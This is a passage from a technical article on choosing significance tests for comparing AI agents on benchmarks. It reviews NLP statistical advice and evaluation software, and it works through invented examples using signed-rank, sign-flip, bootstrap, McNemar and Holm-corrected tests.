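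Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the true lead. Suppose B's true lead is 5 points, 20% of tasks are discordant, and the benchmark has 100 tasks. The power is about 20%. An observed lead has to be at least about 9 points to be significant, and the average significant lead is about 11 points, more than twice the true one.

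## What has the NLP literature advised?

Natural language processing (NLP) researchers compared pairs of systems on shared test sets long before anyone evaluated AI agents, and much of the advice that agent evaluators now follow comes from their work. That work gives the signed-rank test a smaller role than some recent software does.

### From pairing to resampling

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, argued for pairing. Yeh compared programs that find grammatical relations in text, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, and measured recall, the share of relations in the test set that a program finds. Two programs built on different principles tended to find the same relations, with a median correlation of 0.38 between their results. Variants of a single program agreed more, with a correlation of at least 0.5 in 37 of 40 comparisons.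 A test that ignores a correlation of 0.5 overstates the standard deviation of the difference in recall by 41%, so real improvements can look like chance.

Yeh named three tests that avoid this mistake, the paired t-test, the sign test and the signed-rank test, and chose the sign test. A program either finds a relation or misses it, so all nonzero differences are the same size. The exact signed-rank test would therefore have given the same p-value, as it does for agents that run once per task. None of the three tests works for precision, the share of a program's answers that are correct, because the programs give different numbers of answers. For precision, Yeh used a randomization test, which takes the answers that only one program gave and randomly reassigns them between the two. In one comparison, where the programs' precision was 49% and 64%, the randomization test gave a p-value below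 0.04, while an unpaired chi-squared test gave one between 0.1 and 0.2.

The standard machine translation score, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference and pools the counts over the whole test set. The signed-rank test ranks sentence-level differences, so it doesn't test the gap between two systems' pooled scores. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) used the bootstrap instead. From a test set of 300 sentences, the researcher draws 300 at random with replacement, recalculates BLEU for both systems, and repeats this 1,000 times. If one system is ahead in 95% of the resampled sets, Koehn counts it as significantly better. Koehn concluded that 300 sentences can be enough to show a real difference.

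The bootstrap became the most popular test in machine translation. According to *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post about the field, getting significant results with the bootstrap can be "laughably easy". One reason is that Koehn's 95% rule is one-sided. Either system could turn out to be ahead, so one of two equally good systems would pass it about 10% of the time.

Riezler and Maxwell (2005) compared the bootstrap with approximate randomization, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' outputs on randomly chosen sentences and recalculates the gap between their scores. When the score is an average, this is the sign-flip permutation test with a random sample of the sign patterns. The bootstrap gave smaller p-values, which makes false positives more likely. The same tendency later appeared in the information-retrieval simulations.

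Two later papers examined how far a significant result can be trusted. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, found that similar systems reach significance with smaller gains than dissimilar ones, as the covariance term in the paired formula implies. Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014), in *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, found that significance depended heavily on sample size, sentence length and the choice of metric. They estimated that, even with perfect metrics and unbiased data, researchers would need a threshold of about 0.0025 to keep the risk that a significant result is false below 5%. An exact two-sided signed-rank test can't reach that threshold with fewer than ten tasks on which the agents' scores differ. Dror and colleagues cite this paper as one of those that used the signed-rank test.

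### The 2018 guide

Dror and colleagues turned this scattered advice into a procedure. They define the gap as the difference between two systems' scores on a test set, and their null hypothesis is that system A scores no higher than system B. They then sort the tests into three families.

| Family | Tests | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric | Paired t-test | The distribution of the gap is known, usually normal |
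| Sampling-based | Permutation test, paired bootstrap | The distribution is unknown and the dataset is small enough to resample |
| Sampling-free | Sign test, McNemar's test, Cochran's Q, signed-rank test | The distribution is unknown and the dataset is too large to resample |

(Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more systems. Dror and colleagues describe it as an extension to more than two classes of answer, which is a mistake.)

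The table follows their decision tree. The researcher first decides whether the distribution of the gap is known and, if it isn't, looks at the size of the dataset. The signed-rank test is therefore a fallback for datasets so large that resampling would take too long.

Computing time is now rarely a reason to avoid a randomization test. In 2000, Yeh ran 1,048,576 random shuffles per comparison. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 100,000 random sign patterns require about 50 million additions, which a laptop can do in about a second. An evaluator who follows the decision tree with a typical agent benchmark would never reach the signed-rank test.

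The tree also reserves the test for large datasets, where Urbano's simulations showed that asymmetry distorts its results most. The t-test is usually safe on datasets of that size because averages tend towards a normal distribution, as Dror and colleagues themselves note.

The tree could also mislead a reader with a small benchmark. In it, Dror and colleagues recommend the bootstrap or a permutation test for small datasets, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that the bootstrap is less effective on small test sets and count its use there as an error. With 40 tasks, the permutation test is the better choice of the two.

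### A symmetric null and a claim of no assumptions

Dror and colleagues correctly state the signed-rank test's null hypothesis, which is that the differences follow a symmetric distribution around zero. But they introduce non-parametric tests in general as methods that "do not make unjustified assumptions" and are therefore sound when the distribution is unknown. The two statements are compatible only if the researcher wants to know whether the differences are symmetric around zero, whereas Dror and colleagues' own null hypothesis concerns the gap in scores.

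In the fifty-task example, the two agents' averages are equal, so the guide's null hypothesis is true, yet the signed-rank test rejects it. To use this test for that hypothesis, a researcher has to assume that the distribution is symmetric. Urbano found the same confusion in statistics textbooks.

Dror and colleagues also rank the tests by power, placing the signed-rank test above the sign test and below the sampling-based tests, which use the scores themselves. This order holds when the differences are normally distributed, but it can reverse when they have heavier tails. If the differences follow a double exponential distribution, the signed-rank test needs fewer tasks than a permutation test on the mean, and the sign test needs fewer still, about half as many as the permutation test. On a benchmark where most differences are small and a few are very large, the sampling-based tests may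 be the least powerful of the three, although only they test the mean.

Dror and Reichart (2018), in an *Appendix* to the guide, list suitable tests for about twenty evaluation measures. They recommend the signed-rank test for only one, perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. They argue that resampling is unattractive there because a model chooses among a very large number of possible words. This is a weak reason, because a permutation test swaps scores that the researcher has already calculated, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

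For accuracy, the measure closest to an agent's success rate, they recommend the t-test if the average is approximately normal and the bootstrap or permutation test otherwise. They present McNemar's test separately, for tables of outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the guide, where Dror and colleagues treat a t-test on right-or-wrong answers as a misuse even when the score is an average. In practice, the choice of test matters little unless the p-value is near the significance threshold. For the 40-task benchmark on which B alone solved 14 tasks and A alone solved 4, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.016 and the exact McNemar's test gives 0.031.

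### Two problems the guide left open

All of these tests assume that the test items are independent, and Dror and colleagues say this is rarely true in NLP. Their example is the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences from 2,499 *Wall Street Journal* articles, in which many sentences share an article, an author or an editor. Yeh had raised the same problem at the end of a paper 18 years earlier. For agent evaluations, the family-level sign flips that Ding and colleagues used now partly address it.

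The other open problem is cross-validation, in which researchers split a dataset into training and test parts several times and average the test results. The test sets often overlap, so the results are not independent. Dror and colleagues propose calculating a p-value for each split and declaring significance only if, after correction for the number of splits, the test rejects the null hypothesis in all of them, or in more than a number fixed beforehand. Requiring every split to pass is close to the largest-p-value rule that Albinhassan and colleagues apply to repeated runs, and it likewise loses power as the number of splits grows. Few agent evaluators train on their benchmark, but those who tune a harness's instructions on some tasks and test on the rest, over several splits, face the same problem.

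Dror, Peled-Cohen, Shlomov and Reichart expanded the guide into a 2020 book, *Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*. It adds chapters on neural networks, whose scores vary between training runs, and on drawing conclusions from several datasets at once. Card and colleagues published their warning about low power the same year.

### Advice for language models

In 2024, Miller brought the paired approach to language-model evaluation, using the score differences themselves rather than their ranks. The analyst averages the per-question differences between two models and reports a confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of that average. Miller recommends publishing the interval with the correlation between the two models' scores, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages.

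For related questions, Miller uses clustered standard errors. The formula for a paired comparison is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

where d_ic is the paired difference on question i of cluster c, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of questions. Differences within a cluster add up before the analyst squares them, so a cluster in which one model wins everything contributes a great deal. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a single model's score was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, it was nearly twice as large, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

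Miller's formula needs many clusters, and the invented benchmark of 30 tasks used earlier has only six, its task families. B alone solved 14 of the tasks and A alone solved one. The formula gives a standard error of 0.145 for B's lead of 0.433, so the lead is 3.0 standard errors and the p-value is 0.003. A common correction for small numbers of clusters, which slightly enlarges the standard error and uses a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, raises the p-value to 0.041. Flipping the signs of whole families gives a p-value of 0.094, so with this few families the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

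Small benchmarks are a problem even when the tasks are independent. On the six-task table from the first section, where B led by 0.15, Miller's interval runs from 0.02 to 0.28 and excludes zero, although the signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.094. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point gap requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Many agent benchmarks have about 100 tasks.

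Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of confidence interval on 80,000 simulated sets of pass-or-fail results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They knew each simulated model's true accuracy, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval, which relies on the normal approximation, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and clustered standard errors did not fix the problem when the questions came in groups.

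The standard interval fails most obviously when an agent passes all 20 of its tasks, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For a single agent, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which assumes beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely and gives almost the same range. The standard paired interval also has zero width when two agents tie on all 20 tasks, even though 20 ties don't prove that the agents are equal.

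The exact signed-rank test doesn't use a normal approximation, but switching to it in response to these results would change the hypothesis as well as the calculation. Bowyer and colleagues keep the success rate as the quantity of interest and improve the interval around it. Arawjo found that their Bayesian method for paired results deteriorates beyond about 125 items, and many evaluators use larger benchmarks.

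### What the software recommends

Recent toolkits give the signed-rank test a more central role. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a system for evaluating language models on hundreds of thousands of examples and gives rules for choosing a test.

| Type of score | Sample size | Recommended test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | Any | McNemar's test, exact below 10 discordant pairs |
| Continuous, normal | Over 30 | Paired t-test |
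| Continuous, not normal | Any | Signed-rank test |
| Ordinal | Any | Signed-rank test |
| Complex or custom | Any | Permutation test |

The system helps the user choose a test by running the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether the data look normal. On a large dataset, this check detects tiny departures from normality. It will therefore lead users to the signed-rank test for almost every large comparison of scores between 0 and 1, even though Mitra notes that the t-test's assumption holds for large samples.

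This could be a serious problem at the scale Mitra built the system for. Suppose two models have equal average scores on 100,000 examples, but the chance that two randomly drawn score differences add up to more than zero is 50.5% instead of 50%. The signed-rank test would find a significant difference more than 75% of the time.

Mitra reports a Type I error rate of 5.0% for the signed-rank test in 10,000 simulated comparisons. But the two models in each comparison were identical, so this check, like the Coruña simulations, can't reveal errors caused by asymmetry. Mitra also acknowledges that the tests assume independent examples and that the system doesn't yet include clustered versions.

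ADK-Rust's *adk-eval* is a Rust library for evaluating agents. Its comparison tool runs two agents on the same cases and applies the signed-rank test to their scores on each criterion. The user can change the significance level but not the test. The source code of version 1.0.0 drops every difference smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ in absolute value, which removes the zeros, as Wilcoxon recommended. It treats differences within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other as tied, so rounding errors do not separate ties, though they can in SciPy. The code then compares the sum of the positive ranks with a normal curve, using the variance formula for untied ranks and a continuity correction of 0.5.

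The function uses the normal approximation at every sample size, with no exact calculation for small samples, although according to a comment in the code it uses the approximation when the sample is large enough. The table compares the function's p-values with exact ones for examples from earlier sections and for one further split.

| Results | *adk-eval* | Exact signed-rank test |
| --- | --- | --- |
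| Five tasks, B ahead on all, no ties | 0.059 | 0.0625 |
| Eight tasks, ten runs each | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| One run per task, split 14 to 4 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| One run per task, split 15 to 5 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Fifty tasks with equal averages | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The continuity correction prevents the false positive that an uncorrected approximation gives with five tasks. The missing tie correction matters more. With pass-or-fail results and many discordant tasks, it lowers the test's actual false positive rate from 5% to about 2.4%, and it reduces the power of a comparison planned for 80% to about 70%. The 15-to-5 split is significant by McNemar's test but not in *adk-eval*.

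In the last row, the tool would report a mean difference of zero and label it significant. It prints each agent's average and the difference between them next to a p-value for a different quantity. The comment above the function describes the null hypothesis as a zero median. A user who saw "significant" beside a difference of 0.01 would probably conclude that the difference is real. The tool also reports how many cases each agent won, which would at least show the 45-to-5 pattern.

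ADK-Rust's handling of failures could affect a comparison more than the choice of test. If the evaluation of either agent returns an error on a case, the code drops that case for both. If an agent lacks a score on some criterion, the code records a zero. Suppose A solves all 40 cases, while B solves 32 and crashes on the other eight, causing their evaluations to return errors. The tool would compare the agents only on the 32 cases where they tie and report a p-value of 1. It would still give the total as 40 cases, so a user could detect the problem only by noticing that the wins, losses and ties add up to 32.

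The code applies no correction when there are several criteria. Its automated tests check that the p-value lies between 0 and 1, that it equals 1 when there are no differences, and that ten clear wins are significant. None of them compares a p-value with a known correct value.

Arawjo's evalstats, described earlier, handles small samples more carefully. Arawjo would rather emphasize confidence intervals and effect sizes, but includes p-values and tests like Wilcoxon's partly because many journals, conferences and researchers expect them. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for software-engineering research, also recommends confidence intervals and effect sizes, along with a test that suits the experimental design. It recommends reporting average quality, consistency between runs and the precision of the estimates separately.

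### How many papers follow the advice?

Dror and colleagues checked the long papers from ACL 2017, a leading NLP conference, and the 2017 papers in the journal TACL.

| | ACL 2017 | TACL 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental papers | 180 | 33 |
| Reported significance | 63 | 18 |
| Reported significance without naming the test | 21 | 3 |
| Used the t-test | 17 | 2 |
| Used the signed-rank test | 3 | 0 |

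About a third of the ACL papers and just over half of the TACL papers reported significance. Dror and colleagues judged that six of the 42 ACL papers that named their test had used the wrong one. Their criteria covered misuse of the t-test and the bootstrap but not of the signed-rank test, so a paper that applied the signed-rank test to skewed differences would have passed. Only three of the 110 ACL papers that used several datasets corrected for multiple comparisons.

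The 16% figure that Arawjo quotes for benchmark papers comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). They searched 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and NLP conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 expert reviewers checked by hand, leaving 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Of these, 71 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

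The share that ran a significance test may be even lower, because a paper that only printed error bars would also count. The figure isn't evidence that practice has declined since 2017, because Dror and colleagues looked at all experimental papers. Most of those argue that a new method beats an old one, whereas researchers presenting a benchmark may have no favourite among the models they test. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

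Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers use statistical power to justify their sample size and report the uncertainty of every main score. Their review stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover the agent papers of 2026. Some of those, including *AgentRewind* and *GameEngineBench*, report paired tests.

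## Which test suits which agent comparison?

An evaluator can use several tests to check whether one agent has a higher average success rate than another. They differ in their null hypotheses and in how well they handle small or lopsided samples, and they can give different results even on a small data set.

### Twelve tasks, five runs each

Suppose agents A and B each run five times on twelve tasks, with these invented results.

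| Task | A's passes | B's passes | Difference (B − A) | Signed rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | +2 | +8 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | +2 | +8 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | +2 | +8 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | +3 | +10 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −11 |

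B passes 44 of its 60 runs (73.3%) and A passes 34 (56.7%), so B leads by 16.7 percentage points. B is ahead on ten tasks, but it never solves task 12, which A always solves.

For the signed-rank test, the analyst drops the tie on task 1 and ranks the other eleven differences. W+ is 55 and W− is 11. Of the 2,048 sign patterns, 47 have a W− of 11 or less:

- no negative differences (1 pattern)
- one, two or three of the six one-pass differences (6 + 15 + 20 patterns)
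- one of the three two-pass differences (3 patterns)
- the three-pass difference alone (1 pattern)
- the five-pass difference alone, which is the observed result (1 pattern)

Doubling this for the opposite direction gives 94/2,048, or 0.046. Under Pratt's rule, which ranks the zero, the p-value is 0.026.

The paired t-test uses the mean difference, 10/12 or 0.833 passes per task. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 43.67. Dividing by 11 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.99, and dividing that by √12 gives a standard error of 0.575. So t = 0.833/0.575 = 1.45, and with 11 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.175. The 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 9 points in A's favour to 42 points in B's.

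The sign-flip permutation test also uses the mean, but it compares it with the results of reversing signs. The sizes of the differences add up to 20 passes, so B's net lead is at least 10 passes whenever the negative differences add up to 5 or less. This happens in 236 patterns:

| Negative differences | Patterns |
| --- | --- |
| Up to five one-pass differences | 63 |
| One two-pass difference and up to three one-pass differences | 126 |
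| Two two-pass differences and up to one one-pass difference | 21 |
| The three-pass difference and up to two one-pass differences | 22 |
| The three-pass difference and one two-pass difference | 3 |
| The five-pass difference alone | 1 |

The two-sided p-value is 472/2,048, or 0.230.

The tests disagree about B's lead because they give task 12 different weights. B's loss on that task makes up 5 of the 20 passes in the sign-flip test (25%), but only 11 of the 66 rank units (17%). The sign test counts it as one loss out of eleven and gives a p-value of 0.012. The gap between 0.175 and 0.230 arises mostly because B's lead is exactly the observed 10 passes in 103 of the 236 patterns. Counting these patterns as half, as mid-p does, lowers the p-value from 0.230 to 0.180.

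The evaluator should therefore read the transcripts for task 12 before choosing which p-value to believe. If the test environment was broken, the task should be rerun or excluded for both agents. If B really can't do the task, the results are weak evidence that B has the higher average on tasks of this kind, but better evidence that it has the higher average on these twelve. If the tasks are treated as fixed, the scatter among the five runs gives B's lead a standard error of 7.6 points, so the lead is 2.2 standard errors from zero.

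### Why sign flips work for the mean and not for ranks

According to *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), such tests are exact when the null hypothesis implies that a set of transformations leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. For paired differences, the transformations are the 2^n ways of reversing signs, which leave the distribution unchanged if the agents are exchangeable. The p-value is the share of transformed data sets whose test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Since every pattern of signs is equally likely under the null hypothesis, the observed one falls among the most extreme 5% no more than 5% of the time. This argument goes back to a 1952 proof by Wassily Hoeffding and works for any statistic, so the signed-rank test and the sign-flip test on the mean are both exact when the agents are exchangeable.

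If there are too many patterns to list, the analyst can use a random sample of them. The test stays valid as long as the analyst adds the observed pattern to the sample.

The two tests differ when the agents have equal averages but are not exchangeable. Romano (1990), in *On the Behavior of Randomization Tests Without a Group Invariance Assumption*, studied what happens to these tests when the condition fails, and Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that they often remain valid in large samples. For the mean, the reason is simple. After random sign flips, the mean difference has an average of zero and a variance of

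Σd²/n²

where d is a task's difference. The real mean difference also averages zero if the agents are equally good, and its variance is E(D²)/n, which Σd²/n² estimates. In large samples both distributions are approximately normal, so they match, whether or not the differences are symmetric.

Randomly flipping signs gives the rank sum W+ an average of n(n+1)/4, but its real average is close to n²/2 times the probability that two random differences have a positive sum. If that probability is 55%, the two averages differ by 0.6 standard deviations with 50 tasks and by 1.9 with 500.

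Suppose B is 0.1 better than A on 90% of tasks and 0.9 worse on the rest, as in the earlier fifty-task example, but the evaluator draws the tasks at random from a large population. The averages over that population are equal, so a good test of the mean should reject 5% of the time. With 50 tasks and negligible run noise, the signed-rank test rejects in about 98% of samples. The sign-flip test and the t-test reject in about 12%, which is also too often. With 500 tasks, those two tests reject in about 6% of samples, while the signed-rank test rejects in practically all of them.

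The 12% shows the main weakness of the sign-flip test. The test is exact when the agents are exchangeable, but no randomization test is exact in small samples when the hypothesis is only that the means are equal. If large losses are rare and the benchmark happens to contain none, flipping signs can't account for them.

The t-test has the same weakness but is otherwise simpler, since it gives an interval directly. The two tests are also closely related. Flipping the signs of the differences doesn't change Σd², so the t-statistic always rises and falls with the mean, and a sign-flip test gives the same p-value with either statistic.

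Unpaired comparisons need more care. Chung and Romano (2013) show in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that testing for equal medians by shuffling labels between two independent samples generally gives the wrong error rate. Dividing the test statistic by an estimate of its standard error corrects this in large samples.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap simulates drawing a new set of benchmark tasks. The analyst resamples tasks with replacement several thousand times, as Koehn did with sentences, keeping each task's runs together, and recalculates B's average lead each time. The middle 95% of these leads is the percentile interval. For a p-value, the analyst first subtracts the observed mean difference from every task's difference, so that the null hypothesis of equal means holds in the data being resampled. The p-value is then the fraction of resampled means at least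 as far from zero as the observed mean.

The bootstrap doesn't assume symmetry and can handle scores that aren't simple averages. Romano (1989), in *Bootstrap and Randomization Tests of some Nonparametric Hypotheses*, proved that bootstrap and randomization tests agree in large samples under fairly general conditions. He noted, however, that the randomization test may be preferable because it can be exact in finite samples.

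In small samples, the bootstrap percentile interval is too narrow. For the twelve tasks, the standard deviation of the resampled means is 4% smaller than the standard error in the t-test, because the bootstrap divides by 12 instead of 11. The percentile interval also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation, as the t-test does, so in total it is about 15% narrower than the t-test's interval. A resample leaves out task 12, the only one that B loses, with probability (11/12)^12, or 35%.

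In Arawjo's simulations of paired scores between 0 and 1, the 95% percentile bootstrap interval contained the true difference 91.7% of the time with 15 items, compared with 94.9% for the t interval. For pass-or-fail results, the bootstrap interval's coverage was 62.9% with 15 items and 88.6% with 100, averaged over scenarios that included very lopsided ones. Arawjo therefore warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, a warning that applies to many agent benchmarks.

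### Logistic mixed models

A mixed model works with the individual runs instead of averaging them. In its usual form for two agents, the log-odds that a run passes, meaning log(p/(1 − p)), are

μ + u for agent A

μ + β + u + v for agent B

where μ is A's typical log-odds and β is B's advantage. The task effect u makes some tasks harder for both agents, and v lets B's advantage differ from task to task. The model assumes that u and v follow normal distributions across tasks, and the null hypothesis is that β is zero.

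This approach allows unequal numbers of runs and further effects for repositories or harnesses. The term v is essential if the claim is about new tasks. Without it, the model treats B's advantage as the same on every task, and extra runs make the result look more certain than it is. Counting each run as a separate pair causes a similar problem.

The null hypothesis, that β is zero, can also hold when the agents' average success rates differ. Suppose β is zero, A passes every task 88% of the time, and v has a standard deviation of 2. B then also passes its typical task 88% of the time, but its average success rate is only about 77%, because its rate on a task can fall much further below 88% than it can rise above it. An analyst who wants the difference in success rates has to calculate it from the fitted model, not read it off β.

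Mixed models can be unstable on small data sets, as Arawjo also notes for small evaluations. Many tasks in an agent benchmark have only passes or only failures, which give little information about how large u and v are. In the example above, the model would have to estimate four quantities from twelve tasks, one of which behaves unlike the others. A mixed model is more useful with at least several dozen tasks, repeated runs and more than one source of grouping.

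### The Bayesian signed-rank test

A p-value can't show that two agents are equally good. Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test that can, using a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, they set this range to ±1 percentage point.

1. Give each paired difference a random weight, and also give one to an extra difference of zero, which represents the prior. On average the extra one gets half the weight of a real one.
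2. Average every pair of differences, and multiply their weights. Add the product to one of three totals, according to whether the average favours A, favours B or lies inside the region.
3. Repeat with new random weights, 150,000 times in their examples, and count how often each total is the largest.

The shares of the repetitions are the probabilities that A is practically better, that B is practically better, and that the two are practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of a decision-tree program on 54 datasets. The difference was consistent but tiny, so the ordinary signed-rank test gave a p-value below 0.001, while the Bayesian test gave a probability of almost 1 that the two were practically equivalent. In another comparison, the ordinary p-value was about 10⁻⁶, and the probability that the better classifier was practically better was 90%. Moving the extra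 observation to either extreme changed that probability by about one percentage point, so the prior mattered little with 54 datasets.

Like the ordinary signed-rank test, the Bayesian one concerns the sum of two differences rather than the mean. On the twelve tasks, with a region of ±5 points, it gives a probability of about 98% that B is practically better. A is ahead only in the rare repetitions where task 12 gets more than about 29% of the total weight. The 98% is not the probability that B has the higher average success.

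### A guide by design

The table gives a default for each design when the question is which agent has the higher average.

| Design | Suitable test | When the signed-rank test is defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass-or-fail run per task | McNemar's test, exact or mid-p | Valid, but with no advantage |
| Several runs per task | Sign-flip or t-test on task-level differences | When B's advantage plausibly goes the same way on nearly every task |
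| Graded scores | Sign-flip or t-test | When the differences are symmetric with heavy tails, or the scores have no meaningful average |
| Clustered tasks | Sign flips of whole clusters | Only in a clustered version, with the same conditions as above |
| Six to about 15 tasks | Exact sign-flip test | As a secondary check |
| Five or fewer tasks | No test across tasks; shuffle runs within tasks | Never at the two-sided 0.05 level |

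For single runs, the interval deserves as much attention as the test. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds 1 to each of the two discordant counts and 2 to the number of tasks. With b tasks that only B solves and c that only A solves, it is

d ± 1.96 × √(((b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − d²)/(n + 2)), where d = (b − c)/(n + 2)

For the 21-to-8 split between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on *GameEngineBench*, the interval runs from 2 to 21 points. If two agents tie on all 20 tasks of a benchmark, the interval is ±13 points rather than zero.

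With several runs per task, the t-test is adequate for most comparisons with 50 or more tasks, and the sign-flip test is a good default below that. The two usually agree, and if they don't, a few tasks probably dominate the result. The signed-rank test is reasonable if the evaluator decided beforehand that a typical task mattered more than the average, but the report should then give the Hodges–Lehmann estimate and not present the p-value as evidence about the gap in success rates.

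The advice conflicts most for graded scores. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for them because it is slightly conservative in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is familiar. But in the simulations on real scores, Arawjo simulated the null hypothesis by randomly swapping each item's two scores. This makes the differences symmetric, so these simulations, like the Coruña ones, couldn't reveal errors caused by asymmetry. The signed-rank test also had no advantage in power. For scores between 0 and 1, it detected 69.6% of the real differences, compared with 72.9% for the t-test and 72.4% for the permutation test.

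Arawjo's package, evalstats, also prints an interval for the mean next to the signed-rank p-value. On data like the twelve tasks, the p-value would be significant but the interval would include zero. (The package does not accept fewer than 15 items, so it would not run on the twelve tasks themselves.) Arawjo avoided the signed-rank test for pass-or-fail results partly because it disagreed with the interval about three times as often as McNemar's mid-p test did. The same reasoning seems to apply to graded scores.

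For clustered tasks, a test that flips the signs of all the differences in a cluster together requires the cluster totals to be symmetric, but not the individual differences. Totals over many weakly related tasks tend to be close to normal, and therefore approximately symmetric. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2016) develop the theory for this approximate case in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*. The test is therefore useful when there are few clusters with many tasks in each, although a two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six clusters.

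With five tasks or fewer, the evaluator can still learn whether B is better on those tasks, but the conclusion doesn't extend to others. For each task, the evaluator pools both agents' runs and randomly reassigns them to the agents. Suppose each agent runs four times on one task, and B always passes while A always fails. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and two of them separate the passes from the failures completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe the same count in Ronald Fisher's 1935 experiment, in which a colleague tried to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone first into each of eight cups. With several tasks, the evaluator shuffles the runs within each task and adds up the results.

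### What to report

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that reports a comparison in one line, giving the difference, a 95% interval, the name of the test, the p-value and the number of items. Its sign-flip test lists every sign pattern when there are 12 or fewer items and samples the patterns when there are more. Chandrahas checked each routine against an independent reference, such as a separate statistics library or a full enumeration, which is more than adk-eval's tests do.

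A comparison of agents needs a few more details. For the twelve tasks, a full report could read:

> B led A by 16.7 percentage points over 12 tasks with five runs per agent (95% paired-t interval −9 to 42). B was ahead on ten tasks, A was ahead on one, and they tied on one. Each pair is one task, with each agent's runs averaged. An exact sign-flip test gave p = 0.23.

The counts of wins, losses and ties show how many non-zero pairs the test used. A signed-rank report should also include the software details listed earlier, especially the zero rule, which here changes the p-value from 0.046 to 0.026. If the scores are graded, the report should describe the scale and the grader. If the data are clustered, it should include the number and sizes of the clusters and the unit whose signs the test flipped.

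### Comparing many agents

When an evaluator compares all 55 pairs of eleven agent configurations, Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less. It works in four steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all values at 1.
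4. Declare a difference wherever the adjusted value is below 0.05.

The multiplier shrinks because, once the smallest p-value is low enough to reject its null hypothesis, at most 54 true null hypotheses remain. Holm's method is therefore never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction. It also doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, and they aren't independent when every pair of agents is compared on the same tasks.

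*GameEngineBench* (July 2026) ran an exact McNemar test on each of its 55 pairs. Recalculating three of these tests from the published counts shows where the cutoff for significance falls after the correction.

| Pair | Split | Place in order | Raw p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high) and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 18 to 3 | 27th | 0.0015 | 29 | 0.043 |
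| Claude Fable 5 (max) and Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 21 to 5 | 28th | 0.0025 | 28 | 0.070 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) and GPT-5.5 (high) | 21 to 8 | 36th | 0.024 | 20 | 0.482 |

Twenty-seven pairs count as different and 28 as ties. With the Bonferroni correction, 25 would have counted as different. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 count as a tie even though Fable 5 solved 51 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 35.

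The number of comparisons matters more than the method of correcting for them. If the researchers had announced in advance that they would compare only Claude Fable 5 with each of the other ten configurations, Holm's correction would have covered ten tests. All ten adjusted p-values would have been 0.025 or lower, so Fable 5 would have been significantly ahead of every other configuration. Picking Fable 5 because it came top and then correcting for only ten tests would be cheating, since any of the eleven could have come top. An evaluator with one new agent and several baselines should commit beforehand to testing only the new agent against each baseline.

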